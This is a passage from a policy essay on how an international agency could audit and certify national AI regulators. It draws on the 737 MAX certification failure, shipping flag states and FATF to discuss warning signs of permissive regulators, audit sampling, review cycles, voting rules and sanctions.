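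Both 737 MAX crashes involved software called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down if a sensor indicated it was too high. MCAS relied on a single sensor, so one faulty sensor could trigger it repeatedly. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the tail at one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Some FAA engineers never saw an assessment with the new figure, and the FAA had left much of the certification work on MCAS to Boeing's employees. An auditor who checked only whether each required form had been signed would have found little wrong.

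The FAA also failed to ground the aircraft after the first crash, even though its own analysts estimated that the fleet could have 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. Instead, the FAA told airlines to remind pilots how to respond while Boeing worked on a repair.

Other states had relied on the American certificate and had only limited knowledge of MCAS. After the crashes, the European regulator examined the redesigned aircraft for itself and cleared it in January 2021, two months after the FAA. In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the employees a manufacturer chooses for this work and barred the manufacturer from interfering with them.

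In shipping, too, flag states delegate inspection and certification to private companies, and shipowners pay them. The Paris MoU noted in 2025 that these companies were responsible for more serious faults than before, but that none had yet dropped to a lower performance category. This suggests that published ratings can lag well behind a decline in quality.

AI regulators would be under even more pressure to delegate, since most of the people who understand a model work for its developer. The authority could let the developer run the tests but should choose the tests itself and repeat the important ones. The developer also needs to tell the authority about any change after approval. If a developer doubled the planned compute or gave the model new tools halfway through, the authority would have to assess it again, or it might repeat the FAA's mistake of judging an earlier design.

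### Signs of a permissive regulator

An examiner can look for several warning signs, although each could have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | What to check | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The authority never refuses a licence | Withdrawn and amended applications, and notes of early meetings | Developers fixed or dropped weak plans before a decision |
| It often waives licence conditions | Who asked for each waiver, and the evidence for granting it | The condition had become outdated |
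| Many staff come from licensed firms | Earlier jobs, shareholdings, and where staff go when they leave | Few other people have the expertise |
| The country has unreported clusters | Electricity use, satellite images and exporters' chip records | The chips only run finished models |
| Foreign developers arrive in large numbers | Why they left their previous regulator | Cheap electricity |
| Decisions are unusually fast | Hours worked on each file, and tests the authority ran itself | The authority had already assessed a similar model |

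A permissive regulator may be easiest to spot by its lack of refusals, but this is one of the weakest signs in a small country, where the authority decides few applications. Suppose a strict authority would refuse one application in ten. After five decisions, there is a 59 per cent chance that it has refused nobody. After 44 decisions the chance is only 1 per cent, so a lack of refusals would be suspicious. Examiners should not demand refusals, however, because the authority may then ask a friendly developer to submit a bad application for it to reject.

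Waivers can help reveal a permissive regulator because each has a date and an approver. If a national regulator requires an outside security test, then drops the requirement a week before the developer's launch, the examiner can ask what new evidence it had. Former employees of developers can be excellent inspectors, but they should not handle their old firm's files, and a rule against returning to that firm for two years would help. It would be harder to excuse a regulator if several of its lawyers owned shares in the country's only developer.

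Unreported clusters are the most serious sign, since the authority cannot license runs it doesn't know about. At the usual rate per chip, a hidden site with 20,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about five months. The examiner has to find out whether the authority missed the site or chose to leave it off the register.

A sudden influx of ships exposed Gabon's register as permissive. The agency could monitor chip exports and licence registers for a similar influx of AI developers, without waiting for an audit. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho accepts that a government's intentions are hard to prove, and an international tribunal ruled in 1999 that other states could not challenge a ship's registration just because its owner had little connection with the flag state. An AI treaty should not require the agency to prove bad faith. If Varland repeatedly licensed unsafe runs, the agency should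 be able to withdraw Varland's certificate whether the cause was greed or carelessness.

### Why five files are too few

ICAO, FATF and the Paris MoU all have a large supply of cases to learn from. An auditor of AI regulators may have a handful. If an authority wrongly grants a tenth of its licences, and its mistakes are independent of each other, the chance that *n* files include at least one mistake is

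1 − 0.9ⁿ.

If an authority gets one decision in ten wrong, a sample of 22 files has a 90 per cent chance of including at least one wrong decision, but a sample of five has only a 41 per cent chance. When all five decisions are correct, an examiner cannot tell from them that the authority has this error rate.

This assumes that the examiner recognises every mistake. With five files, the chance of finding at least one mistake falls to 23 per cent if a quick reading catches only half of them, and is 38 per cent if a close reading catches nine in ten. Careful reading therefore avoids most of the loss from a quick one, but the small number of licences still limits the chance of finding a mistake.

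With so few files, the agency should read all of them and spend weeks on each. The examiners would repeat important tests, interview staff who had disagreed with the decision, and compare the developer's forecast with what the model could actually do. They could then judge how the authority reasoned as well as whether it was right. If an authority approved a safe model without reading the security plan, the examiners would see from its file that it had been lucky. They would need more access to developers' secrets than the firewall proposed by Trager and colleagues normally allows, which is a serious drawback but hard to avoid.

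The agency could also combine files from several years. Varland produces five files a year, so it would need more than four years to reach 22. By then it might have a different government, and the oldest files would be about obsolete models.

A single bad licence might matter more than a regulator's error rate. Ships under black- and grey-listed flags had much higher detention rates in 2013 than those under white-listed flags, but white-listed ships made up 439 of the 658 detentions reported by Maritime Professional's *Paris MoU Issues Report on Port State Control*. A port can tolerate that because it inspects the ship itself and most faults can be repaired. An AI agency may not get a second chance to catch a dangerous model licensed by a generally good regulator.

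### How often to review a certificate

A fixed cycle is simple and treats everyone alike, so no state can claim that the agency has singled it out. But the state knows when the examiners will come and can tidy up beforehand. A long cycle would also be far too slow for AI. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), and Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself* (2026), put the doubling time for the length of task that AI can complete at about four months. If that continued, a six-year cycle would span

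72 ÷ 4 = 18 doublings,

or growth by a factor of 2¹⁸, about 262,000. A system that could do an hour's work at one audit could do about 130 years' full-time work at the next. Hardly anyone should expect the trend to run that far, and longer tasks are not a direct measure of danger. But even half as many doublings would multiply the length by 512, and the examiners' questions would be useless long before the second visit.

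Continuous monitoring avoids this gap. Varland's authority would send the agency its decisions, waivers and incident reports as they happened, and exporters would report large chip sales. But the agency would mostly see what the authority chose to send. Constant reporting would also take up the time of the authority's small staff, who might start writing files for the examiners instead of supervising the developer.

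A combination of regular audits, monitoring and expiring certificates seems best. States with a large data centre would have a full audit every year, with some unannounced visits, and the agency would monitor them between audits. Each certificate would expire after 18 months unless the agency renewed it. That term would leave time to deal with a late report.

Expiry dates can be misused, however. At the end of 2017, the European Union recognised Switzerland's stock exchanges as equivalent to its own for one year. It extended this once, then let it lapse in June 2019 during a dispute over a wider treaty, although nobody had found that the exchanges had become worse. To prevent this, an AI certificate should renew automatically if the examiners find no serious fault or fail to finish on time.

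The agency's chief examiner should be able to order an extra review without a vote. Some events should trigger one automatically, such as the dismissal of the authority's head, a minister's decision to overrule a refusal, or a serious incident that the agency learns about from the press. Other states and whistleblowers could ask for a review, but they would have to provide evidence so that a rival couldn't keep Varland's authority permanently occupied with reviews.

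### Who votes, and what happens to existing licences

The agency could use something like FATF's grey list as a step between full certification and none. It would publish its concerns about a national authority and set a deadline of perhaps 90 days for addressing them, and chip exporters and customers could decide how to respond. The national authority would be barred from licensing new training runs in the meantime, because otherwise developers would rush to get their applications approved before the deadline.

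If Varland missed the deadline, the voting rule could decide the result. Suppose 20 other members vote and a decision requires 15 of them. Six friendly states could then block a motion to withdraw the certificate. If the certificate instead ended unless 15 members voted to keep it, six hostile states could end it. The second rule suits this purpose better, as long as it applies only after the examiners have reported a serious failure. Under a similar rule in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so no permanent member could protect Iran with its veto. The sanctions returned in September 2025, over Russian and Chinese objections.

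Varland should be able to appeal to an independent panel, which would decide within about 60 days. No single member should be able to stop the panel from working. At the World Trade Organization, the United States blocked the appointment of appeal judges, and by December 2019 too few remained to hear cases. A government that loses a case there can now often avoid a binding result by appealing, because the appeal body has no judges. To keep Varland from using an appeal in the same way, its power to license runs should stay withdrawn until the panel decides.

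Licences already issued need separate rules. Cancelling them all would punish developers that had done nothing wrong, but keeping them all would let bad decisions stand. Training runs in progress could pause while the agency's inspectors checked them. A developer can save its model and resume later, so it would lose time but little work. If 50,000 chips rent for $2 an hour each, a ten-week run costs $168 million in computing, and a 30-day pause would add $72 million if the developer had to keep paying. To limit the cost to innocent developers, inspectors should start with the runs closest to completion and let each one resume as soon as they can.

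Models already on the market could stay there unless the authority licensed them while it was failing. Another certified authority would repeat the main safety tests on those models, starting with the most capable. It could order the developer to withdraw a hosted service that failed these tests, but it could not recall published weights, which is another reason to act at the first warning signs.

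### Could the agency suspend a powerful member?

International bodies have suspended a large power, but seldom for failing an audit. The Paris MoU suspended Russia's membership in May 2022, and FATF did the same in February 2023. Both acted after Russia invaded Ukraine, when most other members already wanted to isolate it. FATF has not put Russia on its blacklist since the invasion, despite repeated requests from Ukraine.

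Governments are much more reluctant to act against a powerful state when it is a partner. In February 2019 the European Commission proposed a list of 23 places with weak controls on money laundering, including Saudi Arabia and four American territories. Saudi Arabia and the United States protested, and the EU's member states unanimously rejected the list a month later. The same governments seem very unlikely to vote to close their markets to all American AI because an auditor had criticised an American regulator.

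An automatic penalty has a better chance because nobody has to vote for it. The United States lost its vote in UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation, in 2013, after two years without paying its dues. It did not pay to get its vote back, and it left at the end of 2018. It rejoined in 2023 and is due to leave again at the end of December 2026. An AI agency could likewise take away a large member's vote but could not make it stay, and if the member left, the examiners would lose access to its regulator.

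The 737 MAX case suggests a more limited penalty. Foreign regulators grounded one aircraft and reviewed its design themselves, but they went on accepting most other American certificates. An AI treaty could let the agency suspend part of a state's certificate, such as its licences for models above a certain size or for a developer that had become too close to its inspectors. Other states would then stop relying on those licences and test the models themselves before allowing them on the market. The United States or China might still retaliate. But a government could defend refusing those licences to voters more easily than a complete break in trade, and it would not need the consent of the state that had failed.
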